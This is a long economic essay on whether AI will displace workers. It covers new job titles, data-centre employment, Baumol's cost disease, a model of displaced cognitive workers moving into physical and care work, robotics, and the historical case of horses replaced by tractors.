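New work goes mostly to people entering the workforce. In both 1950 and 2011–2023, workers under 30 were the most likely to hold new job titles and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, even within the same occupation. People with more education were also more likely to hold them. Autor and colleagues followed individuals from the 1940 census to the 1950 census and found that 19 percent of those who had been in new work in 1940 were in new work in 1950, compared with 7 percent of those who had been in older occupations.

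The kind of new work has also changed. In 1950, more than four in ten people with new job titles worked in production or office support, which paid mid-level wages. Recently, more than four in ten have been professionals or managers. Among people without four years of college, new work in health and personal services, which usually pays less, has overtaken new work in factories and offices. A machinist displaced in 1950 could hope for a new kind of factory job at similar pay, which is much harder to find now.

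People in new work earn about a sixth more than others on average, mostly because new job titles are common in well-paid occupations. Among people of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap is 1.8 percent. It is 3.8 percent for technology-related titles such as database administrator and 1 percent for the rest.

Job titles that entered the index between 2000 and 2018 carry a pay premium of nearly 5 percent, compared with about 1.6 percent for those from 1980 to 2000 and none for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think that employers pay extra because few people can do a new job at first, and that the premium fades as others learn. The premium might instead arise because abler people, who would have earned more anyway, choose new work. But among people with the same 1940 pay, those who had been in new work that year still earned slightly more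 in 1950, which fits an advantage from having learned something scarce.

Government spending created some of this work. During the Second World War, Washington paid for large factories around the country. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that received none, leaving out the main manufacturing centres. The two groups had equal shares of new work in 1940. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, a small difference of 35 jobs for every 10,000 workers. The gap was about twice as wide in manufacturing. Nearly all of the additional new work was in job titles linked to technology. Some of it went to people who had lived and worked in those counties before the war, who were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in new work by 1950. The effect also depended on factories that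 needed many workers.

### Could AI take the new tasks too?

The argument that AI will break this pattern has three premises:

- New technology and rising incomes will go on creating new tasks.
- In the past, people got the new tasks because machines could not do them.
- AI will be able to learn a new task as soon as someone defines it.

If all of these are true, the shirt company gives its new market research straight to a machine and hires no one to do it.

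Two hundred years of history support the idea that new tasks will keep appearing, and AI that speeds up invention should create more of them. It is harder to prove that people got the new tasks because machines couldn't do them. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume something very similar in their model, where people have an advantage over machines in newer tasks. They don't explain this advantage, but it is why new tasks increase demand for labor in the model, which they call the reinstatement effect.

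Autor and Thompson offer an explanation for why people did new tasks first. Until recently, engineers could automate a task only by writing down every step, and people do many things without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up in 1966 as "we know more than we can tell". A new task is especially unlikely to have written rules, so people did it until somebody worked them out. AI learns from examples instead, which Autor and Thompson consider the profound difference between AI and earlier machines. They do not think AI is unusual in outdoing people, since chainsaws and pocket calculators do too.

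The most disputable premise is therefore that AI will learn new tasks at once. A system that learns from examples needs some, and a truly new task has none until somebody has done it. People would then be the first to do new work, though perhaps not for long. A human expert trains successors one at a time over months or years, but once an AI system has learned a task, a company can run thousands of copies of the system. A premium that used to fade over decades might then last a few months. In chess, a person and a computer playing together beat either one alone for a while, until computers improved so much that the person added nothing. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way.

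In *Agent Manufacturing*, Yilei Zhang (2026) argues that each wave of factory technology created work one level above the tasks it took over. When machines replaced craftsmen, factories hired more operators and supervisors, and when automation replaced operators, they hired more engineers, schedulers and planners. AI agents are now meant to do the planners' work, and Zhang sees no obvious level above that except overseeing the agents. Factories had barely begun to use such agents, however. In a survey Zhang cites, only 9 percent of the reported systems came with evidence of real deployment.

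### Scarce expertise and responsibility

Autor and Thompson argue that the pessimists commit what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount for people to become expert in. They argue that pay depends on how scarce a skill is, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on which of its tasks AI takes over.

Around 1980, the jobs of accounting clerks and inventory clerks both looked likely to disappear. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and between 1980 and 2018 the clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Software and scanners took over the hardest part of inventory clerks' work, tracking stock and working out prices, and left the counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do the job after that, and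 over the same period the number of inventory clerks rose by 175 percent while their wages fell by 13 percent.

Computers thus helped an existing occupation absorb workers by making it easier to enter, without creating a new kind of work. AI could do the same for health care if it allowed nurses to make diagnoses that only doctors make now. But newcomers still need a task that machines cannot do, and machines may later become able to do it. Amazon, which hired huge numbers of people for this kind of warehouse work, is now trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots.

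In the first of two futures that Autor and Thompson sketch, new work appears that nobody can foresee. Few farmers in 1900 could have pictured an economy with software engineers and cosmetologists, and the United States now has more than half as many people in data science as in farming, fishing and forestry. People might guide AI systems, interpret their results for a particular customer, or decide which problems deserve attention. But the people who benefit will rarely be the ones who are displaced. A radiologist whom AI outperforms at reading scans will probably not become an AI researcher, and the new work may come too slowly or demand too much of the people who need it.

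In the second future, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and labour is no longer scarce. Workers now receive about 60 percent of the value that rich economies produce. Without that income, most people would have nothing to exchange for things that remained scarce, such as seaside houses and social status. Autor and Thompson worry about how such a society would share its income and what would replace work as a source of purpose. They also doubt that democracy would survive if most citizens looked like claimants rather than contributors. Among other things, they propose giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, so that people would own part of the technology that replaced them. They are confident that most adults will still have recognisable jobs in 2030 and much less sure about 2040 and 2050.

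People's past failure to foresee new kinds of work is good evidence that new tasks will appear, but weaker evidence that people will do them. Farmers' grandchildren found work in hair salons and software firms because no machine of the time could cut hair or write programs.

Other replies do not depend on what AI can do. Zhang argues that people should keep governing factories, by setting goals, deciding how far to trust the AI agents and auditing the results, even if AI could do this equally well. The reason is that when a company harms somebody, a person must be able to answer for the decision, and a court cannot punish a program. Laws can turn this need for accountability into jobs. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk.

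There may be few such jobs. One attendant watched four checkout kiosks in Tawil's shop, and an engineer who only approves an agent's decisions could probably cover the work of many planners. If she cannot follow the agent's reasoning, her approval provides someone to blame but adds little safety, and her employer will have less reason to pay for it once the law no longer requires it.

If AI replaced only cognitive work, new kinds of jobs would still appear where the work needed hands or physical presence, as wind turbine and nail technicians' jobs do. But professional and managerial jobs, where new work has recently been most common, are the most exposed to AI, so new work would absorb fewer displaced workers than it did after World War II. If AI and robots could do nearly everything, new tasks would employ people only where the law required human workers or customers wanted them.

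### The AI industry as an employer

In the nineteenth century, railways and factories hired conductors, machinists and repairmen while other machines ended older trades. The AI industry is attracting investment on a similar scale. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American spending on data centres and their equipment could reach $8.2 trillion by 2032, or about 2.8 percent of GDP a year. Railway investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, and investment in electrification averaged 1.1 percent between 1905 and 1925.

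A campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts of power costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power lines and substations, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computer equipment. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, points out that such a centre typically employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of buildings and equipment per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere in the economy.

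Krugman estimates that the capital going into data centres by 2032 will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects this to lower wages rather than leave ten million people unemployed. The estimate assumes that the money would otherwise have gone into other investments, which he thinks the evidence so far supports, and that those investments would have created jobs at the average rate. But many of them would have given better equipment to people who already had jobs. His comparison is therefore a good measure of how few people a data centre needs, but a much rougher guide to how many jobs will be missing.

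Some data centres employ more people per dollar invested. *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, by Bahar and Wright, reports that Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, cost more than $2.5 billion and has over 300 operating jobs. That is still about $8 million a job, more than ten times Krugman's average. By contrast, the contract for the huge Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, requires only 57 permanent jobs, Quartz reports.

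Supporters of data centres point instead to the people who build them. The Nebraska campus employed 1,300 construction workers at its peak. The think tank ITIF (2026) reports that such jobs can pay up to 30 percent more than ordinary construction work. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called a shortage of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's American data centres, and some of its electricians travel 75 miles to work, Fortune (2026) reports. Nationally, the boom is visible but still modest. Specialist contractors for non-residential building added 95,000 jobs between August 2024 and early 2026, not all of them for data centres, according to another Fortune (2026) article. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 8.3 million construction jobs in June 2026.

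The most optimistic forecast comes from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed. It expects data centres to generate 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones, according to CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers*. The construction figure equals more than half of all current construction jobs, so it probably adds up jobs over many years. CBS News also reports that the country has about 4,000 data centres and 3,000 more planned or under construction. The permanent jobs come to about 100 per site across those 7,000 sites, in the middle of Krugman's range. Their total is small compared with half of today's cognitive jobs, which would be roughly 50 million.

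Data centres also create work nearby, in hotels, restaurants and telecommunications, but researchers disagree about how much. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) compared counties before and after their first data centre with similar counties that had none, and found that employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years and roughly 3.5 percent in the longer run. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting gains, with the effect on construction strongest early.

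Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a summary of Bahar and Wright's research, gives a much lower figure of 100 to 200 jobs for a typical county, with no rise in wages. Simple comparisons are unreliable mainly because companies choose places that are already growing, so Bahar and Wright compared counties that got a data centre with counties where a company had announced one and then cancelled it. This comparison is fairer, but it relies on only 52 cancelled projects, and they have already revised their results once. None of these studies can show a national gain, because a county's new workers may have left jobs in another county.

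Suppliers may offer longer-lasting work than construction. Computer equipment makes up two thirds of the cost of a campus, and chips go out of date far sooner than buildings, so manufacturers have to keep making new ones. But many of those jobs are in Taiwan and South Korea, and chip factories are heavily automated.

If AI replaced only cognitive work, companies would still need electricians and pipefitters for as long as they kept building data centres. An accountant who lost her job would need a four- to five-year apprenticeship to become one. Quartz notes that people who sign up now will qualify at about the time the hardest phase of construction may be ending. Electricians can find work in other buildings, but robots that could wire a data centre could wire those too.

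## Services, care and trades: moving into work that AI does not do

If AI took over most office work, displaced workers would have to look mainly for jobs that need a person on the spot. Wiring data centres is one such job, but far more people cook, clean, drive, mend roofs or help patients wash. Americans have already made one large move of this kind, from factories into services.

American factories employed 19.6 million people at their peak in June 1979 and 12.8 million in June 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Factory employment fell in each of the five recessions after the peak and never fully recovered from any of them. Factories lost a little over 2 million jobs between the peak and the start of 2000, then 5.8 million in the next ten years. The number of Americans at work still grew, from about 99 million in 1979 to 163.6 million in November 2026, the latest figure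 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Almost all of the growth was in services, including hospitals, schools, law firms and hotels.

### Why slow work takes a growing share of jobs

In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. A Beethoven string quartet needs four players for about as long today as it did when he wrote it, while factory workers now make many times more per hour and their pay has risen. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, or young musicians would choose other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive, but only relative to things that machines have made cheap. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

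Suppose 100 workers earn equal pay. Fifty make ten chairs a day each, and fifty are carers who each look after five patients. Then a machine lets each chairmaker produce 40 chairs a day, while carers still manage five patients each. A day's care for one patient used to cost as much as two chairs and now costs as much as eight. How many people then work in each job depends on how far buyers switch from care to chairs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if buyers keep the same mix of chairs and care whatever the prices.

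| Elasticity of substitution | Chairmakers | Carers | Chairs a day | Patients a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 50 | 50 | 500 | 250 |
| 0 (same mix as before) | 20 | 80 | 800 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 | 1,333 | 333 |
| 1 (same split of spending) | 50 | 50 | 2,000 | 250 |

*A worked example of Baumol's mechanism, with rounded figures. Wages are the only cost, and everyone has a job.*

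If the elasticity of substitution between chairs and care is zero, 30 chairmakers become carers and the country has 60 percent more of both, although carers work no faster than before. If the elasticity is above one, buyers switch from care to cheap chairs and carers lose their jobs. Americans kept buying health care and schooling as these became more expensive, partly because governments and insurers paid much of the bill.

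Baumol's mechanism also requires that machines cannot do the slow work. Much of the service work that grew after 1979 was slow because people did it by reading, writing and talking. Accountants, lawyers and managers could not speed up as chairmakers did, so the economy needed more of them. AI can speed up their work, so many of the jobs that took in the children of factory workers are now exposed to automation, as factory jobs were.

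### What former factory workers earned

In the example, a chairmaker who turns to care work earns as much as before. Few real factory workers managed that. In the towns that lost factories to Chinese imports, the jobs that disappeared mostly paid middling or high wages, according to *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. The new jobs were in clinics, schools, shops, restaurants and hotels, which tend to pay less than other employers for the same kind of worker. Autor and colleagues find that factory workers had not fully recovered their lost earnings by 2019. People without a college education and those who had earned little before fared worst.

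Changing industry explains only part of the earnings that displaced workers lost. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings in the long term. Their pay began to slip before they left, and the losses were large even for those who found jobs at similar firms. So part of a long-serving worker's wage seems to be for something the next employer will not pay for, such as knowledge of one firm's machines and people. The figure comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s, when the western half of the state had double-digit unemployment (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), so it may overstate the loss in better times.

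Many displaced workers end up without work or earning less even when unemployment is low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66 percent had work again, but only 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64 did. Of those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. National unemployment was only 4.5 percent two months before the 2026 survey.

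These figures cover every industry, and many of the workers went back to the same line of work. Sales and office workers found jobs about as often as construction and repair workers, so there is no sign yet that losing an office job is harder to recover from. Training can help people move into growing fields. One programme that prepared people for health care jobs raised their earnings by more than $5,000 a year nine years later, according to Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption*.

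### A model of the move out of cognitive work

Korinek and colleagues apply Baumol's logic to AI, with cognitive work as the sector where productivity rises. In their model, all other occupations form a second group whose work AI does not affect. This group includes builders, mechanics, drivers, cooks, cleaners, guards, factory workers and care assistants.

The three scenarios differ mainly in how much AI does by the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI can help with or take over half of all tasks in the economy, and firms use it 60 percent of the time that they could, so they use it for 30 percent of all work, or about half of cognitive work. AI more than doubles productivity wherever firms use it, does 90 percent of that work without a person, and creates no new tasks for people. In the substantial scenario, firms use AI for 12 percent of all work, and one new task appears for every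 four that AI takes over. In the modest scenario, they use it for 4 percent, and one new task appears for every two that AI takes over.

Demand for cognitive workers then falls because the rest of the economy cannot keep up with AI. If software draws the plans for a house in an afternoon, builders still need months to put it up. Extra plans cannot replace their work, so spending shifts towards the builders. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, although published estimates range from below one to above one. Under their assumption, demand for builders, carers and other physical and personal workers grows as fast as the economy at a given wage, and each 1 percent rise in their pay reduces it by half a percent. If people could change occupation freely, the equations imply that by 2030 the extreme scenario would have about 39 percent more people in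 physical and personal work and 23 percent fewer in cognitive work.

People cannot change occupation freely, and pay takes time to adjust. With fewer tasks to do, cognitive workers could all keep their jobs only by accepting much lower pay, but employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they lay people off instead. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year. The speed of adjustment determines how much of the loss falls on wages and how much on jobs. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If the gap took about seven years to halve, cognitive wages would be slightly higher than without AI, and 24 percent would be unemployed. Korinek and colleagues chose a middle value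 because the evidence on how fast wages adjust is mixed.

Laid-off workers then have to find jobs in the other group. In normal times one in seven job-finders changes group, counting moves in both directions. Among job-finders who had lost cognitive jobs, 19 percent moved into physical or personal work, while 11 percent of those who had lost physical or personal jobs moved into cognitive work. The share changing group was 28 percent for former sales and office workers but only 10 percent for former managers and professionals. To match these rates, Korinek and colleagues assume that searching for work outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They cut this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that changing group gets harder when many people try it at once and the new jobs do not exist yet. Nobody can measure these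 lower figures yet, because AI has not displaced enough people.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
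| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

*Results for the start of 2030, from Korinek and colleagues. The top three rows give the percentage difference from an economy without AI, and the fourth gives the percentage change. Without AI, the unemployment rates would be 2.9 and 3.8 percent.*

The substantial scenario looks manageable because other occupations grow by 4.6 percent, well within what American employers have done before. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what they expected of AI. When the typical answers were put through the model, the results were close to this scenario.

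### Thirteen leave and five arrive

In the extreme scenario, most displaced cognitive workers have not moved into other work by 2030. Out of every 100 people in the labour force before AI, about 60 had cognitive jobs, 36 had other jobs and four were unemployed. By 2030 cognitive employment is 21.5 percent lower, a loss of about 13 of the 60 jobs. Unemployment has risen from about four to 12, which accounts for eight of the 13 workers. The remaining five have moved into other jobs, such as building, restaurant work and care.

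For every 100 people in the labour force, those employers would have taken in about 14 if people had been free to move. They are short of about nine workers, while 12 people are looking for work. Much of the 34 percent pay rise for physical work comes from this shortage, so plumbers in the model earn more partly because few accountants have managed to become plumbers. The pay rise would shrink as more people moved into this work, and in the long run everyone in the model earns the same wage.

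The model may be too pessimistic because it assumes that new workers join the two groups in proportion to their current size, regardless of which is hiring. In the telephone towns, young women went where employers were hiring, and young people today would probably do the same. The model also includes nurses and teachers among the workers AI displaces, although much of their work must be done in person.

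The model also makes the results look too good by assuming that people who change occupation earn the full new wage at once. According to the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, re-employed workers usually take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent, and those who change occupation take the biggest cuts. The model also leaves out weak spending. In the extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower than without AI. Laid-off lawyers would eat out less and put off a new kitchen, so restaurants and joiners would have less reason to hire them. The total wages of cooks and builders rise by nearly as much as cognitive pay falls, which could replace much of that spending, but those gains also depend on customers continuing to buy.

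Almost all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare together, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology. If investors were slower to build the data centres and equipment that AI needs, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent lower than without AI, instead of 10 percent higher.

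The extreme scenario still leaves nearly four fifths of cognitive jobs in place. Of the 163.6 million Americans at work, about 102 million have cognitive jobs and 61.5 million have other jobs. If four fifths of the cognitive jobs disappeared instead, about 82 million people would be displaced, and the other occupations would have to grow to about 143 million, or 2.3 times their present size, to employ them all. Nurses, doctors and teachers make up about 12 percent of employment. If they all kept their jobs and four fifths of other cognitive jobs disappeared, these three professions and the noncognitive occupations would together still have to grow by about 80 percent.

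No single industry could come close to this. If construction doubled in size, it would take in about one in ten of the 82 million. Health care, the steadiest source of new American jobs, added about 30,000 a month over the year to October 2026, nearly half of all job growth. At that pace it would need more than two centuries to absorb them all. Employers would hire faster if so many people were available, but customers would then have to want more than twice as much building, cooking and care as they buy now. Some of that demand exists, since many old people get less help than they need and many houses need repair. But some physical jobs would disappear along with the offices, such as cleaning and guarding them or cooking lunch for commuters.

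### How long physical work stays open

Physical work will absorb displaced workers only until robots can do it more cheaply. When Google DeepMind announced its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* model in November 2026, it described a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96 percent of the time. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

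A robot that packs 500 parts in a shift and gets 96 percent of them right leaves 20 for a person to deal with. One person could look after several such robots, as the attendant does with the checkout kiosks, so results like these already threaten packing jobs. They are much weaker evidence that robots could replace carers. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a care home if it meant dropping one patient in 25. A care robot would also have to work in bathrooms that are all different, whereas a production line is designed to be the same every time.

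The simulated test may matter more, even though its score was worse and a simulation leaves out much that goes wrong with real machinery. Engineers used to build a separate control system for each robot task. If a language model can control a robot, companies that improve the model for office work may also improve the robot.

AI could also speed up robotics by helping to design robots, which is cognitive work. The model could not show this effect even if it ran past 2030, because research in the model never extends what AI can do. Korinek and colleagues find, however, that physical work holds research back because people still have to build and test things, and robotics needs more of that work than most fields.

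Higher wages for physical workers would lead employers to adopt robots sooner. In the cotton industry, the high pay of hand weavers made a mediocre power loom worth buying. Private-sector workers who are not supervisors earned an average of $32.86 an hour in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that wage, few employers would buy a robot that cost $40 an hour to run. If pay rose 34 percent, to about $44, the same robot would save them money.

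Robots spread more slowly than software because someone has to build each one. Even if a robot worked almost round the clock and did the hours of four people, replacing the 61.5 million Americans in non-cognitive jobs would take about 15 million robots. In practice it would take more, because some work, such as serving lunch or roofing, is wanted only at certain hours. Physical work would probably remain available to people for some years after AI could do most cognitive work, though for longer in some jobs than in others.

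Jobs that an office worker could start next week, such as packing and sorting, are similar to work that robots did for Mercedes-Benz. Repairing old houses and helping frail people look safer, but repair takes years to learn and care work often pays badly. A 45-year-old accountant who began an electrician's apprenticeship in 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032, and could work in the trade until about 65 only if robots remained unable to wire a house for another fifteen years or so.

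### How much people want a person

Some customers may want a person even if a machine does the job as well. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a May 2026 speech that physical presence and skill with people will be worth more as AI takes over intellectual work, and that "the egghead class" will lose status. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports that Cowen has shifted two thirds of his time towards mentoring, public speaking and similar work. Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist who Cowen thinks is right about many things, expects the "relational aspect" of work to become scarce and therefore valuable. These are opinions, and better evidence about what customers choose is mixed.

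Thousands of musicians played in American cinemas until films got soundtracks in the late 1920s. Audiences accepted recorded music and the musicians lost their jobs, although people still paid to hear live music elsewhere. Chess fans still follow human grandmasters, even though computers have long been far stronger. People will pay to watch other people perform, but one grandmaster or singer can entertain millions, so this taste supports few jobs. A taste for human carers would support many more, because each carer can look after only a few people at a time.

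People may also want less human contact than they expect. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported on an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, in which an AI interviewed some of the applicants by voice. Of the applicants who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI over a human recruiter. Job interviews are stressful, and many people would rather not have a human judge them, so the result may not carry over to nursing or teaching.

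A 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak is more relevant to care work. People who described a difficult situation felt more heard after reading an AI's reply than a human's, but a reply made them feel less heard if they thought an AI had written it. On this evidence, people value knowing that a person has paid attention to them, even when that person responds less well than an AI. Employers could exploit this by having a person sign or deliver what an AI has written, which would take fewer workers than having people do the whole job.

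Schools offer some support for Cowen's view. When schools taught online in 2020 and 2021, pupils in many countries learned less than usual, even though they still had human teachers. Children seem to need an adult in the room. But if AI gave the lessons, the adult might only have to keep order, and many more people could do that job, for less pay. Something similar happened to inventory clerks when software took over the hardest part of their work.

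The growth of health care employment shows that people want care, but not that they want human carers, because they have hardly any alternative yet. If a human carer cost $25 an hour and a robot $3, a family that could afford 20 hours of human help a week might choose five and use the robot for the rest. Insurers and governments, which pay for much of this care, would save money by using robots and would not themselves lose the human company. Slow institutions may protect jobs for longer than customers' preference for human workers does. Cowen estimates that government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, which make up 40 to 50 percent of the American economy, will be very slow to adjust to AI.

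If AI replaced only cognitive work, care and teaching would keep many people employed because the work has to be done by hand and in person, even if customers had no preference for a human. If robots could do this work too, Baumol's mechanism would stop, since care would get cheaper along with everything else, and these jobs would depend on customers who would pay extra for a person. Carers, teachers and musicians could still buy one another's services, but to get food, electricity and housing, some of them would have to sell their services to the people who owned the robots and the land.

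## Horses and comparative advantage: when machines can do every task

Working horses are the best-known case of machines taking over a whole class of work and no other work absorbing the displaced workers. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) count 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms at their 1918 peak, and 20.7 million old enough to work in 1923. By 1960 fewer than 3 million were left.

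In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief warned that people would lose their place as the most important input to production, as horses had on farms. American unemployment had passed 10 percent the year before, after rising from one recession to the next, but the rise then stopped. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), technology disrupted workers' lives and contributed to wage inequality without steadily raising unemployment. Leontief was at least too early, and whether he was wrong depends on why horses lost their work and whether people are different.

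### How horses lost their work

Until about 1900, machines mostly increased the demand for horses. After the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one within three years. But trains brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses had to take them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on an internet forum. In the United States, the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* Growing demand and new tasks absorbed horses much as they absorbed people.

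The first tractors could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, so they did not look like a general replacement for horses. A 1915 tractor sales booklet said that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. Manufacturers then removed the limitations one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 could cultivate between rows and power the machines it pulled, and rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses for any job.

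Horses got cheaper as tractors replaced them. After inflation, a horse in 1925 cost less than half as much as in 1915, and cheaper hay cut the cost of keeping one. Southern farmers kept their animals longest, partly because tractor dealers in California shipped them horses that farmers there had traded in. The lower cost of horses was equivalent to a pay cut for workers, and it delayed their replacement by perhaps two decades.

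The population then shrank mainly because breeders produced fewer replacements. In the main breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) typically fell by more than two thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. The average age of working animals rose from about nine in 1923 to more than twelve in 1935. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. In labor-market terms, most of the adjustment came through fewer new entrants.

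A farmer has reason to keep a horse only if its work is worth at least as much as its upkeep. In the forum essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but its advantage is smaller in ploughing, and each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth $1 a day to the farmer. If its feed, stable and care cost $1.25 a day, the farmer gets rid of it.

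The labor of caring for the animals mattered as much as their feed. By 1944, tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of farm work a year, 760 million of which had gone into looking after animals.

### What people have that horses lacked

Commonweal explains that the usual reply to Leontief is that people can learn new jobs. That ability helps only while there are other tasks to move to. Horses also adapted, moving from coaches to delivery carts when engines could not yet make deliveries.

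Unlike horses, people buy things, and their wants may have no limit. Brynjolfsson and McAfee don't find this reassuring, because people travel far more than they did in 1900 and this hasn't helped horses keep their work. Firms also have little reason to keep workers on as customers. If wages collapsed, all firms would lose sales, but a single firm that kept its clerks for that reason would pay their full wages and get back very little of their spending.

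Two other differences between people and horses matter more. People can own the machines, or shares in them, and live on the income, and they can vote. Leontief joked that horses with the vote might have got money out of Congress, according to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a New York Times column. Alaskans voted two to one to put part of the state's oil revenue into a fund, which now pays residents a yearly dividend ($1,884 in 2014). But the poorer half of the population generally owns little more than 5 percent of all wealth, according to the economist Thomas Piketty, whom Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote. Shares and votes either replace wages with another income or make somebody pay for a job, but they don't create work that an employer wants done.

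As horse numbers fell, fewer animals competed for the remaining work. But the human population doesn't shrink when demand for labour falls, so more of the adjustment has to come through lower pay.

The economist Brian Albrecht is more optimistic in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). He argues that demand for human labour would vanish only if every dollar spent went to products with no human work anywhere in their supply chain. Suppose AI does all the work in 85 percent of the economy, and the other 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, where wages make up at least 30 percent of the cost. Workers would still receive at least 4.5 percent of all income.

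This is the wrong test, because demand for horses did not vanish either. About one in ten horses was left in 1960, and racing and riding still employ them today. If the labour share fell from about 60 percent now to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay the same. Albrecht correctly notes that a smaller share of a larger economy can still be a larger amount, but his calculation does not show how much larger the economy would be.

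### Why a company might hire a worse worker

In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues rejected the idea that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything. Even if machines are better at every task, they can't be better by the same margin at all of them, so people will have a comparative advantage in something. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) replaced "workers" with "horses" in their statement of this argument. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but the work they could do was not worth enough to cover their feed and care.

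The principle of comparative advantage is sound. Suppose a company owns a server that can check ten engineering drawings or answer 100 customer letters in an hour. A clerk needs ten hours to check one drawing but can answer four letters in an hour. The server is 100 times as fast as the clerk at drawings and 25 times as fast at letters. Customers will pay $20 for each drawing checked and want as many checked as the server can handle, so an hour of server use is worth $200.

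The server could answer the clerk's hourly output of four letters in 2.4 minutes, but in that time it could check drawings worth $8. The company therefore gains by hiring the clerk at any wage below $8 an hour, although the server is far better at answering letters.

The same calculation limits her wage. If the clerk asks for $9, the company will use the server. The most it will pay for an hour of her work is the value of the computing that would replace it, which can change for reasons unrelated to her.

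| Situation | Value of an hour of the server | Letters it answers in an hour | Highest wage for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $200 | 100 | $8.00 |
| More valuable work for the server appears | $1,000 | 100 | $40.00 |
| Servers become plentiful | $50 | 100 | $2.00 |
| Better software for answering letters | $200 | 1,000 | $0.80 |

*A worked example. The clerk answers four letters an hour in every row.*

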